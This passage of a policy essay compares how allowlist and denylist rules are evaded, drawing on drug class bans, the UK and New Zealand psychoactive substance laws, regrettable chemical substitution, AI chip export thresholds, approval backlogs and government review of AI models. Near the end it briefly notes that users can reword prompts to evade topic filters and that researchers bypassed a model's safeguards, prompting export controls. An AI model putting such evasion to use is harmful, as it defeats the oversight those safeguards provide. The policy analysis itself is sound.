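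China adopted its own class rule in May 2019. Until then, Chinese companies could legally make and export variants that China hadn't listed, as the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019) explains. Direct shipments to the United States then nearly stopped. American customs officers seized fentanyl or its variants arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018 and 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669.

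Criminal groups had begun to buy the ingredients from China and make fentanyl in Mexico. Felbab-Brown's *China and Synthetic Drugs Control* (2022) still called China the principal, though indirect, source of American fentanyl. The class rule had covered finished fentanyl but only some of the chemicals used to make it. China has since been adding those chemicals to its lists, and in November 2025 it restricted exports of 13 of them to North America, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

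American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, then fell by about half, to 37,393 in 2025. Many other things changed in the years after the 2019 ban, so we can't tell from these figures whether it helped.

The other way to evade a class rule is to sell a drug outside the class. In Europe, opioids called nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl variants since 2019. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* reports an association between the two countries' class rules and the rise of such drugs, but this doesn't prove that the rules caused it. Sellers didn't have to invent nitazenes, because a Swiss drug company had made them in the 1950s while looking for a better painkiller than morphine. Two have been under international control since 1961, and *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* (2026)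 lists 30 more that have turned up recently.

China controlled nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and early evidence suggests this may substantially cut Europe's supply. Sweden had already reported a possible replacement in February, cychlorphine, which belongs to a family called orphines. Between June 2024 and January 2026, EU countries reported 18 deaths of people who had taken orphines, mostly cychlorphine. China has since controlled the orphines too.

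Each class rule still makes evasion harder. A seller who used to need one new molecule now needs a new family of molecules, and there are fewer of those. EUDA credits such controls with helping to reduce the number of new drugs appearing each year. Class rules can also move production without ending it. China's 2021 class rule on synthetic cannabinoids made some popular ones scarce in Europe, but there are now signs of production there.

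Class rules also ban things that nobody has examined. In 2021, American health officials weren't sure they could ever evaluate the whole fentanyl class, because most of its members didn't exist yet. At least two close relatives of fentanyl have no potential for abuse, and the DEA's definition leaves them out only because someone had tested them. Others might be useful medicines. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, is similar in structure to controlled opioids. Scientists may study the banned class with a permit, and all 28 who had applied by 2021 got one, usually in about two months. But research groups said that some scientists, especially junior ones, choose other subjects to avoid the paperwork, and the approval figures don't include these wrongful blocks.

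### Britain bans everything psychoactive

The United Kingdom tried default-deny in May 2016. Its Psychoactive Substances Act bans making or supplying any psychoactive substance for human consumption, except alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs already controlled under an older law.

The Act's list of exempt substances is short because law-abiding people use so few kinds of psychoactive substance. It is about as close as a law can come to Ranum's list of 30 programs. Nobody needed to amend the list in the Act's first two and a half years, and the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no known evidence that the Act had harmed legitimate trade in exempt substances.

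The Act largely ended open sales. Police identified 332 shops that had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and most British websites stopped selling them before the ban began. Prices appear to have risen. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. According to the review, the Act was probably the main reason for the fall.

However, street dealers took over much of the trade, and existing heavy users were harder to influence. In prisons, use stayed widespread and in some cases increased. Deaths involving these substances fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Samples also became stronger, though this happened in other countries too. Humphries (2022) reviewed the later evidence in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* and saw a gap between politically convenient legislation and real reductions in harm.

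New drugs also kept appearing, although default-deny should have removed the reason to invent them. The Home Office suggests two reasons. The older drugs law has heavier penalties, so dealers still benefit from selling drugs that only the new Act covers. Chemists also design drugs for a world market, and many countries still use denylists.

Some defendants who sold nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued in court that it was a medicine and therefore exempt, and others argued that it wasn't psychoactive. The courts rejected both arguments. Defendants can still dispute what a wide ban covers, but prosecutors no longer have to prove that a new drug resembles an old one.

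### New Zealand's empty list

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 also banned unlisted drugs, but a company could get a product listed by proving that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. Before the Act, shops sold between 200 and 300 unregulated products, and officials had to show that each was harmful before they could stop its sale.

The regulator has never fully approved a product. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) reports no approvals as of December 2018. No company has applied for one, according to a note on the ministry's register of approvals.

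The main reason is that companies cannot use animal tests to support an application for approval. Showing that a new drug is safe normally requires such tests. In the months after the Act took effect in July 2013, people marched against the possibility of tests on animals, especially dogs, and more than 40,000 signed a petition against them. New Zealand's Parliament responded with the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014*, which lets the expert committee use animal results to reject a product but not to accept one. No adequate substitute for the tests existed, so no company could supply the proof that the law demanded.

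Cabinet first agreed to allow tests on rodents only, after officials mistakenly told it that rabbits were rodents. International guidelines for reproductive safety call for tests on one rodent and one other species, usually a rabbit. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Amendment to the Psychoactive Substance Act 2013* (2014) warned that a rodents-only rule would stop the Act from working as intended, but Parliament then chose a stricter rule.

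For its first ten months the Act had the opposite problem, because it allowed the sale of products that nobody had formally assessed. It gave interim approval to products that had been on sale for three months without raising safety concerns, to avoid creating a black market overnight. By early 2014 the regulator had withdrawn 12 products after reports of seizures, psychotic episodes and other reactions, which left 35. It struggled to identify the other dangerous ones because callers to the poisons centre usually blamed "synthetic cannabis" without naming a brand. Companies sold about 3.5 million packets before Parliament cancelled every interim approval in May 2014.

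New Zealand had promised a different rule from Britain's but ended up with roughly the same one. Researchers noticed fewer medical emergencies from synthetic cannabinoids later that year, so the complete ban may have helped at first. But an illegal market developed, and the ministry lost most of its ability to monitor what people were taking. Convictions under the Act rose from 7 in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and by late 2018 the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to these drugs.

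### BPA-free

When an industrial chemical is banned, companies usually look for a substitute that does the same job, with no intent to break the law. The substitute most likely to work is a close chemical relative, which may be harmful for the same reason. Chemists call this regrettable substitution. It resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem in AI.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and food can linings, and it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011, and the United States did the same in 2012. Many makers of "BPA-free" goods switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which has the same two rings of atoms joined by a different link. After the EU restricted BPA in till receipts in 2020, the European Chemicals Agency found that paper makers were replacing it with BPS. In laboratory tests BPS affects hormones in many of the same ways, and the EU now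 classifies it as toxic to reproduction.

In 2024 the EU adopted a rule for food packaging that covers BPA and any other bisphenol that regulators have classified as hazardous in certain ways. The rule only partly treats bisphenols as a class, because someone still has to test and classify each one first. A new bisphenol could go through the same cycle in materials that don't have an allowlist of their own.

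The chemicals known as PFAS, which make pans non-stick and coats waterproof, went through a similar change. In 2006 eight large companies agreed with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop using one of them, PFOA, by 2015. DuPont replaced it with a related chemical marketed as GenX. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Its 2016 figure for PFOA was 20 billionths, so the replacement looked more toxic than the original. The EPA has since cut the PFOA figure to a small fraction of the GenX one, so the switch may have reduced the harm after all, but it took well over a decade to learn this.

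There are more than 10,000 PFAS, so a regulator that assessed 20 a year (an invented figure) would need more than 500 years to assess them all. Supporters of regulating PFAS as a group argue that assessing each one is unnecessary, because nearly all of them either last for a very long time in the environment or break down into others that do, which makes mistakes hard to undo. In 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an EU restriction on the whole group.

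Manufacturers reply that the group includes gases, liquids, solid plastics and many medicines, which don't all carry the same risks. The proposal partly accepts this. It exempts the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other laws regulate, and gives some other uses extra time. The class rule is strongest where the members of the class share the harmful property. A definition based on structure can only approximate that property, so exemptions have to correct it.

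### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

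Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a version of the much faster H100, followed. Both were legal. In October 2023 the government removed the condition about links. It also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies selling several small chips to do the work of one large one.

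Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. Under the new rule, a chip with a density like the H20's needed a licence if it scored 2,400 or more.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link, gigabytes per second | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
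| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The rule did have an effect, since the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which makes it much worse for training a large model. But running a trained model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the original H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory and link speeds.

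The government soon changed direction and agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20. In January 2026 it made considerably stronger chips eligible for case-by-case approval, provided they had a score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Companies can therefore get around a numerical threshold by designing a product just below it or by lobbying to have it raised.

### Ingredients that companies approve themselves

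The US Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind when it wrote the exemption for substances that experts generally recognise as safe. Companies now usually bring new food ingredients to market through this exemption.

A company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies. It reviews the published evidence, often pays a panel of experts to endorse its conclusion, and starts selling. Notifying the FDA is voluntary. If the company does so and the agency raises difficult questions, the company can ask it to stop the evaluation, which doesn't by itself take the ingredient off the market. The FDA can still act against an unsafe ingredient, but only if it knows the ingredient exists.

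Nobody has an exact count of the substances that companies never reported. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research charity, estimated that there were about 1,000. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter rules, counted 766 new food chemicals between 2000 and 2021, and companies had used the exemption for 756. Those 756 include substances whose makers did notify the FDA, so the figure measures how widely companies use the exemption, not how many ingredients went unreported.

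The people who review an ingredient's safety are rarely independent of its manufacturer. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to the agency between 1997 and 2012, so their sample left out companies that did not share their reviews. In every notice, the reviewers worked for the manufacturer, worked for a consultant it had hired, or sat on a panel that the manufacturer or consultant had chosen.

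In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. Nearly 400 people reported falling ill, some with liver damage, and many went to hospital. The FDA had no record of anyone showing it that the flour was safe. In 2024 it concluded that tara flour didn't qualify for the exemption for ingredients "generally recognized as safe". On paper, American law forbids unapproved additives, but a denylist would have produced much the same sequence of events.

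Most self-certified ingredients are probably harmless. Many are extracts, enzymes or sweeteners similar to ones people already eat, and reviewing a full petition for each would take the agency a lot of time. But the exemption also covers ingredients whose safety is doubtful, and the company decides whether its own ingredient is safe.

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-certification. The agency then announced plans for a rule that would make companies notify it of every ingredient they consider exempt. Self-certification without notice remains legal until such a rule takes effect. Requiring notice would be weaker than requiring approval, but it would give the agency a list to check of ingredients it has never seen, whose number is unknown, much as the EU's register did for chemicals.

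### 62,000 old chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to compile an inventory of the chemicals in use in the United States. A company that wants to make a chemical missing from the inventory has to notify the agency first so that the agency can review it. About 62,000 chemicals, including BPA and PFOA, were already in use when these reviews began in 1979 and went onto the inventory without a safety review.

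The EPA could restrict an old chemical, but it had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos, but a court threw most of it out in 1991. By 2016 the EPA had restricted only a handful of the old chemicals. That year Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement and ordered the agency to start reviewing old chemicals. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

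Some grandfathering is hard to avoid. If the law had banned every unreviewed chemical in 1979, much of American industry would have had to stop. The mistake was to give the old entries no expiry date. Companies gained nothing by testing old chemicals, while new and possibly safer ones had to be reviewed. When the EPA asked companies which chemicals they still used, it also found that only about 40,000 of the 86,000 then on the inventory were active.

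### Predictions for AI rules

These records suggest how people might evade AI rules, but no government has run an AI list long enough to test these inferences.

People will probably get around denylists of topics faster than denylists of drugs. A chemist needs a laboratory and weeks of work to try a substitute, but a user can reword a question in seconds and a program can try thousands of versions. Rules about an answer's likely effect should be harder to evade than rules about its wording, just as Britain's effect-based definition avoided arguments about chemical similarity. Someone would still have to judge the effect, and experts disagree about it for many questions in biology.

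A threshold for computing power will probably produce models just below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties, even if better methods made its model as capable as one trained with twice as many. The H20 case suggests measuring more than one property, including what the finished model can do. It also suggests letting officials lower a threshold as well as raise it, which the bill wouldn't allow.

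If a government required approval for frontier models, developers would have good reason to argue that their next release didn't count as a new one. Exemptions for small updates to approved models, for internal use and for research all sound reasonable, as exempting salt and vinegar did, but ten small updates could add up to a very different model. Developers might also choose and pay the evaluators who decide whether an exemption applies. Requiring developers to report every use of an exemption would at least let the government see how fast its use was growing.

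Models already in use when a law took effect would almost certainly stay on the market, since banning them would disrupt millions of users. People would build new products on these old models, partly because the models needed no review. If each old model's entry on the list had an expiry date, as South Korea's provisional pesticide limits did, regulators would have to decide on it later, at least for models that run on a company's servers.

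Finally, a government could ask for proof that nobody can supply. If a law required developers to show that their models could never help with an attack, the register of approved models would probably stay empty, as New Zealand's has. Many businesses would obey, and casual use would fall, as it did in Britain when the shops closed. People determined to misuse a model would look for one released before the law or in another country.

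## Approval backlogs: drugs, chemicals, sunscreens and novel foods

Even when companies can supply the proof an allowlist requires, a regulator has to review it. A slow regulator keeps every new product off the market for longer under default-deny, whereas under default-allow it leaves some harmful products on sale for longer. Under default-deny, an application that the regulator never decides has the same effect as a refusal. In the formula for choosing a default by risk, raising the share of value lost to waiting from 20% to 80% was enough to make a review worse than a ban.

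### Ninety applications or ninety-nine

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the delay. If applications arrive at an average rate of λ a month and an agency can decide μ a month, the mean time from submission to decision, in months, is

1/(μ − λ)

The mean number of applications pending is λ/(μ − λ). For an agency that can decide 100 a month, this gives:

| Applications a month | Mean time to decision | Mean number pending |
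|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |

If an agency can decide 100 applications a month, an increase from 90 applications a month to 99 adds only 10% to its work but makes the average wait for a decision ten times as long. This happens because applications arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save the spare time from a quiet week for a busy one. For the same reason, a small increase in capacity can shorten delays considerably. An agency that receives 99 applications a month halves its delay if it can decide 101 a month instead of 100.

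If more than 100 applications arrive each month, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. At 110, the queue grows by ten a month. After five years, about 600 applications are pending, and a new one waits six months.

The formula assumes that applications arrive at random, that review times vary a lot (most are short and a few very long), and that one team takes applications in order. It also assumes that no applicant withdraws and that both rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. Real agencies break all of these assumptions. If every review took exactly the same time, the delay at 99 applications would be about half as long. If the agency instead had 100 reviewers who each needed a month per application, a decision would take slightly more than a month even with 90 arrivals. So the formula can't predict a particular agency's decision times, but in all these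 versions delays rise steeply near full capacity.

### Two months before the deadline

In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a new drug. The next year Congress let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. By 2001 the average was 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

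The original deadline for reviewing a drug was 12 months, and the FDA faced funding cuts if it missed it (Harvard News Office, 2008). In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months for ordinary drugs and kept the 6-month limit for priority ones. The FDA promised to meet these limits for 90% of drugs. The average approval time can still exceed the deadline, because the FDA can meet it by telling a company to collect more evidence and apply again.

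Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his Harvard colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They used the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). After the 1992 law, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to be approved in the last two months before the deadline as at any other time in the review cycle. This pattern didn't exist in the four decades before the law.

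After 1993, the FDA approved 97 drugs in that two-month window before the deadline, and 14% of them later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs, according to MM+M. That is about 14 drugs against 6, so reclassifying a few drugs would noticeably change the result. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and be riskier regardless of the deadline. But the most difficult ones should run past the deadline, and drugs approved in the months after it had fewer problems than those approved just before it.

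FDA staff disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal that had published it. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a richer dataset.

At the lower rate, about 3 of the 97 drugs would have had problems instead of 14. If the law brought all 313 drugs to market 14 months sooner, which generously credits it with the whole improvement in review times, it gave patients about 365 extra drug-years of access. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how many people each drug helped or hurt, which these counts don't include.

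### New chemicals and the 90-day limit

Before 2016, a company could start producing a new industrial chemical once a 90-day review period had ended, unless the EPA had acted to stop it. In 2016, Congress required the EPA to make a formal decision about each new chemical's risk before production can start. The EPA still has 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 more, but if it misses the deadline, the chemical now stays off the market until it decides.

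The EPA has rarely met its 90-day limit for reviewing new chemicals. Of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically finished less than 10% on time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). These reviews included 1,163 notices for new chemicals, and the EPA took 181 days or more 53% to 90% of the time, National Law Review reports. Some of these delays were legal, because the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*). Applicants may fear that if they withhold permission, the agency will hurriedly reject their chemical.

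GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had faced delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed their relations with customers, ten said it had affected them financially, and six said it favoured existing chemicals over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO didn't check the companies' accounts of their losses. But the complaint about existing chemicals makes sense, since the oldest ones never had to pass a review.

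On 1 June 2026 the EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The agency received 192 new-chemical notices and 242 requests for exemptions in fiscal year 2024, so the backlog equaled about sixteen months of submissions at that rate. It had fallen by only 13 since January, and at that pace would take about 18 years to clear.

The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts differently. It lists 453 new chemicals under review in late May, of which 416 had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year. The council represents manufacturers and wants faster reviews, but by both its figures and the law firm's, the agency is far from meeting its 90-day legal limit.

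Chemicals held up in a backlog like this may still be harmful. In roughly the first half of 2026, the EPA found that only 13 new substances or uses were unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. In all its other completed reviews, it found that the chemical might pose such a risk, which leads to an order restricting how companies make or use it. If the agency is right about even some of these, skipping the reviews would have let people use harmful chemicals without protection.

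### Twenty-one years for a sunscreen

Bemotrizinol is a sunscreen ingredient that absorbs ultraviolet light. Its maker, now part of DSM-Firmenich, first applied in 2005 to have it added to the American list of permitted sunscreen ingredients, according to AJMC (2026). The FDA added it on 10 June 2026.

By then people in Europe, Australia and Asia had used it for decades, and Canada had approved it in 2023 (Holland & Knight, 2025). It was the first new ingredient on the American list in 26 years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Here Comes the Sun(screen)*. The American list now has 17 ingredients, compared with more than 30 on the EU's.

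The EU also uses an allowlist for these filters, so the choice of default doesn't explain the gap. The United States regulates sunscreen as a drug, and the FDA asks for more evidence than European regulators do. People may rub sunscreen over most of their skin for decades, which is a reasonable argument for caution. But Americans kept using older filters while they waited for the new one, and the delay did not make the older filters safer.

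Congress tried to speed up approvals with the Sunscreen Innovation Act of 2014, which set deadlines for the FDA to respond to pending applications. The FDA met the requirement to respond by telling applicants that it needed more safety data, and the Act added no new filters to the list.

The CARES Act of 2020 worked better for bemotrizinol. It replaced the old procedure for non-prescription drug ingredients with a shorter one, in which the FDA proposes an order, takes comments and issues a final version. DSM applied again in September 2024, and the FDA published its proposal in December 2025. The final order followed six months later and was the first to add an active ingredient by this route, according to Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026). It allows concentrations of up to 6% (Federal Register, 2026).

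The second application took about 21 months, far less than 21 years. But DSM could draw on two decades of extra evidence and use abroad, so an entirely new filter might take longer.

### Europe stops the clock

The EU requires approval for any food that people there didn't eat in significant amounts before 15 May 1997. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has nine months to give an opinion once it has a valid application, and the European Commission then has seven months to draft the approval. These legal deadlines add up to 16 months.

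*The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation in the European Union* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) covers 292 applications submitted between 2018 and October 2024. The average time from submission to a published opinion was 937 days, or 2.56 years, not including the Commission's seven months. The researchers work for the company FoodChain ID.

Much of the time passes while EFSA's nine-month clock isn't running. The clock starts only after EFSA has checked that an application is complete, which took 299 days on average. The scientific evaluation took another 629 days, but EFSA stops the clock whenever it asks the applicant for more information. It did so 2.7 times on average, and applicants took about 130 days to answer each time. By the official clock, EFSA overran on only 24 of the 93 applications it had finished. EFSA's own averages for the evaluation are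 222 days without the pauses and 647 with them (EFSA (2025)).

Applicants caused some of the delay themselves, since the time they took to answer questions made up 47% of the evaluation time. But 30 applications failed because the companies hadn't notified the authorities of their studies in advance. EFSA took an average of 297 days to reject each one, although it could presumably have made this simple check in the first week.

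The averages for finished cases probably understate the wait. When Le Bloch and colleagues collected their data, 107 applications were still under evaluation and another 62 had not yet reached that stage. In 2023 EFSA completed 22 assessments against a target of 42, while companies submitted 34 new applications, so the queue was probably growing.

EFSA confirmed that the food was safe in 79 of 91 published opinions. Le Bloch and colleagues suggest that such a long process may be excessive when most applications succeed. But companies are less likely to apply with a food they suspect is unsafe, and EFSA may have needed some of the extra data to confirm that foods were safe. EFSA had safety concerns about eight of the foods. If those eight were harmful and the other 83 harmless, forbidding unreviewed foods would be better than permitting them if a harmful food did more than about ten times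 as much damage as a harmless one did good.

A delay of two and a half years takes up about an eighth of the useful life of an ingredient that would sell for 20 years, but most AI models would be out of use before the delay ended.

### Paying for more reviewers

When an agency is near capacity, a few more reviewers can shorten the queue a lot, and fees can pay for them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews as quick without the added safety problems (Psychiatric Times).

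Critics of the 1992 drug law objected that fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies whose products it judges. An agency's authority to collect fees can also expire. Fees pay for roughly a quarter of the EPA's new-chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). Congress has extended the EPA's authority to collect them only until 11 December 2026, and it postponed wider reform as the midterm elections approached (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). If an agency could decide 100 applications a month and received 90, losing a quarter of its capacity would make its backlog grow by 15 a month.

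An agency can also move important applications to the front of the queue. In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would give priority to chemicals for data centres (EPA, 2025). This helps the companies that qualify, but everyone else waits longer unless the agency adds reviewers. Someone has to decide which applications are important, and companies will lobby over that decision.

### When nobody answers in time

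A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. The EPA routinely exceeds its 90-day limit, and the chemical under review still can't be sold. Penalizing the agency, as the drug law did, may make reviewers rush. Agencies can also meet a deadline by asking for more data, as the FDA did with sunscreens.

Deemed approval goes further by automatically approving an application if the regulator does not respond by the deadline. The United States had a similar rule for new chemicals before 2016. Applicants know the longest they might have to wait, but a product is approved whenever its review is unfinished at the deadline, even if the reviewer would have found a reason to reject it.

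In the earlier cost example with a harm of 1,000, a ban cost 4.95 on average and a review cost 2.99, with the reviewer missing 10% of harmful items. Suppose the agency finishes only 80% of its reviews on time and the rest of the items go through unexamined. Then 28% of harmful items get through and the average cost rises to about 4.8, barely better than a ban. If the agency finishes only half of its reviews on time, the cost is about 7.5. Deemed approval therefore suits agencies that are nearly always on time, although they need it least. The EPA finished less than 10% of its reviews on time, so deemed approval would have put most new chemicals on the market before the agency had finished reviewing them.

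Under deemed approval, an agency that expects to run out of time may also refuse applications as a precaution, which could include some that it would otherwise have approved late.

### Somebody else's review

Accepting another country's approval saves an agency from repeating the work. Japan did this when it adopted hundreds of pesticide limits set elsewhere. If the FDA had accepted Canada's approval of the sunscreen filter bemotrizinol, Americans could have had it about three years sooner.

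A regulator that relies on a foreign approval also adopts any mistakes in it. The best-known case against automatic reliance is thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in Europe when the FDA delayed its approval to ask for more evidence. Doctors then discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Reliance is safest when the foreign agency asked the same questions about the same use, and when its decision can be checked against years of experience, as with bemotrizinol.

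Companies could also pay accredited private reviewers to do part of the work. The Senate EPW Committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”* describes a draft bill from early 2026 that would give chemical companies a faster review if they bought a certification from an EPA-accredited assessor before applying. The draft would also sort chemicals into four tiers so that the EPA could spend less time on familiar kinds and more on new ones. It had not become law when Congress postponed the reform.

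Private assessors can add capacity much faster than a government can hire. But a company chooses and pays its assessor, as it does with the experts who endorse new food ingredients, so a strict assessor may lose customers. The EPA can deal with this by repeating some assessments and withdrawing accreditation from careless assessors, though the certificate saves little time if the EPA repeats every assessment.

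### Approval on trial

Provisional approval lets people use a product while its maker collects the rest of the evidence. The FDA's version, accelerated approval, lets a drug for a serious illness go on sale if it shows an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. The company normally has to confirm later that patients live longer or feel better.

From 2011 to 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. For their original uses, 33 later received full approval, 8 still had provisional status, and 11, about a fifth, were withdrawn after patients had already used them. Two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons.

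The FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, usually by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Drugs with full approval often get new warnings too, so these figures don't measure the extra risk from early approval. They do show that regulators learn a lot about a drug's safety after it goes on sale, which is why provisional approval needs continued monitoring.

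A one-in-five chance of losing approval may be a reasonable risk to accept in a drug for a dying patient, but much less so in a new sweetener.

### Which mammals Belgians may keep

Belgian law allowed people to keep only the mammals on a list. Andibel and another association, for animal breeders and hobbyists, challenged the law, and Belgium's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such a list was compatible with the free movement of goods. The Court ruled on 19 June 2008 in case C-219/07, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2008) summarizes.

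A list like this restricts trade, because it stops people in one country from buying animals that are legal to sell in another. The Court nevertheless accepted it on conditions, which the Belgian court had to check. The operative part, also in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the following:

- The authorities must draw up and change the list using objective criteria that don't discriminate.
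- There must be a procedure for adding species, and people must be able to use it easily.
- The authorities must decide within a reasonable time.
- If they refuse, they must give reasons, and the applicant must be able to challenge the refusal in court.
- They may refuse to list a species, or to make an exception for an individual owner, only if keeping the animal poses a genuine risk to the interests that the law protects, such as animal welfare or public health.

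The last condition removes much of the difference between an allowlist and a denylist. Keeping an unlisted mammal is illegal, but once somebody applies to have it listed, the authorities need evidence of danger to refuse. They can't refuse a harmless species just because nobody needs it as a pet. The EU's own list of food additives is stricter, because an additive must meet a technological need as well as be safe. The Andibel conditions apply to national lists that restrict trade between member states, so they don't invalidate that requirement.

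The Court didn't specify how long a "reasonable time" is. A difficult toxicology review can justify more time than a review of whether hamsters are safe pets, but a wait as long as the one for bemotrizinol would be hard to defend. The time limit also protects the right of appeal, because an applicant can ask a court to examine the reasons for a refusal only after the agency has given them.

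## Government approval of AI systems in practice

In June 2026, American officials held back two companies' newest AI models, although no US law required developers to ask permission before releasing a model. China registers chatbots before the public may use them, and the FDA authorises medical devices that contain AI. In all three cases, officials are reviewing technology that changes much faster than products such as sunscreen.

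### An order that disclaims licences

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

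Axios reported in May that a draft of the order asked for access at least 90 days before public release. The final order cut this to a maximum of 30 days before release to trusted partners. It doesn't limit how long a model may stay with those partners, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait well over a month to reach ordinary customers.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance". Just Security published an argument that the administration could lawfully have created one only under an existing statute or a new law. The disclaimer only stops officials from citing the order as their authority for a licence, and doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws.

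Developers who decline a review face no penalty. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that those who decline may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that a government store of sensitive details about AI models would attract thieves.

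### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The models had been released three days earlier, and the department acted because Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations have Mythos back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

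Officials had some reason to act. The model behind Fable is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and someone had just bypassed the safeguards meant to block that use. Nobody could have known immediately how much the bypass allowed, so suspending access for a few days while testers checked would have been defensible.

But Anthropic's tests found that much weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but if it is roughly right, the suspension was mostly a wrongful block.

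Nationality was also a poor predictor of who might misuse the model. The controls applied to a Canadian hospital's security team but not to an American criminal. Export rules use citizenship because they are meant to keep technology from foreign countries, whereas a trusted-access scheme can base access on what applicants do and how well they protect their accounts.

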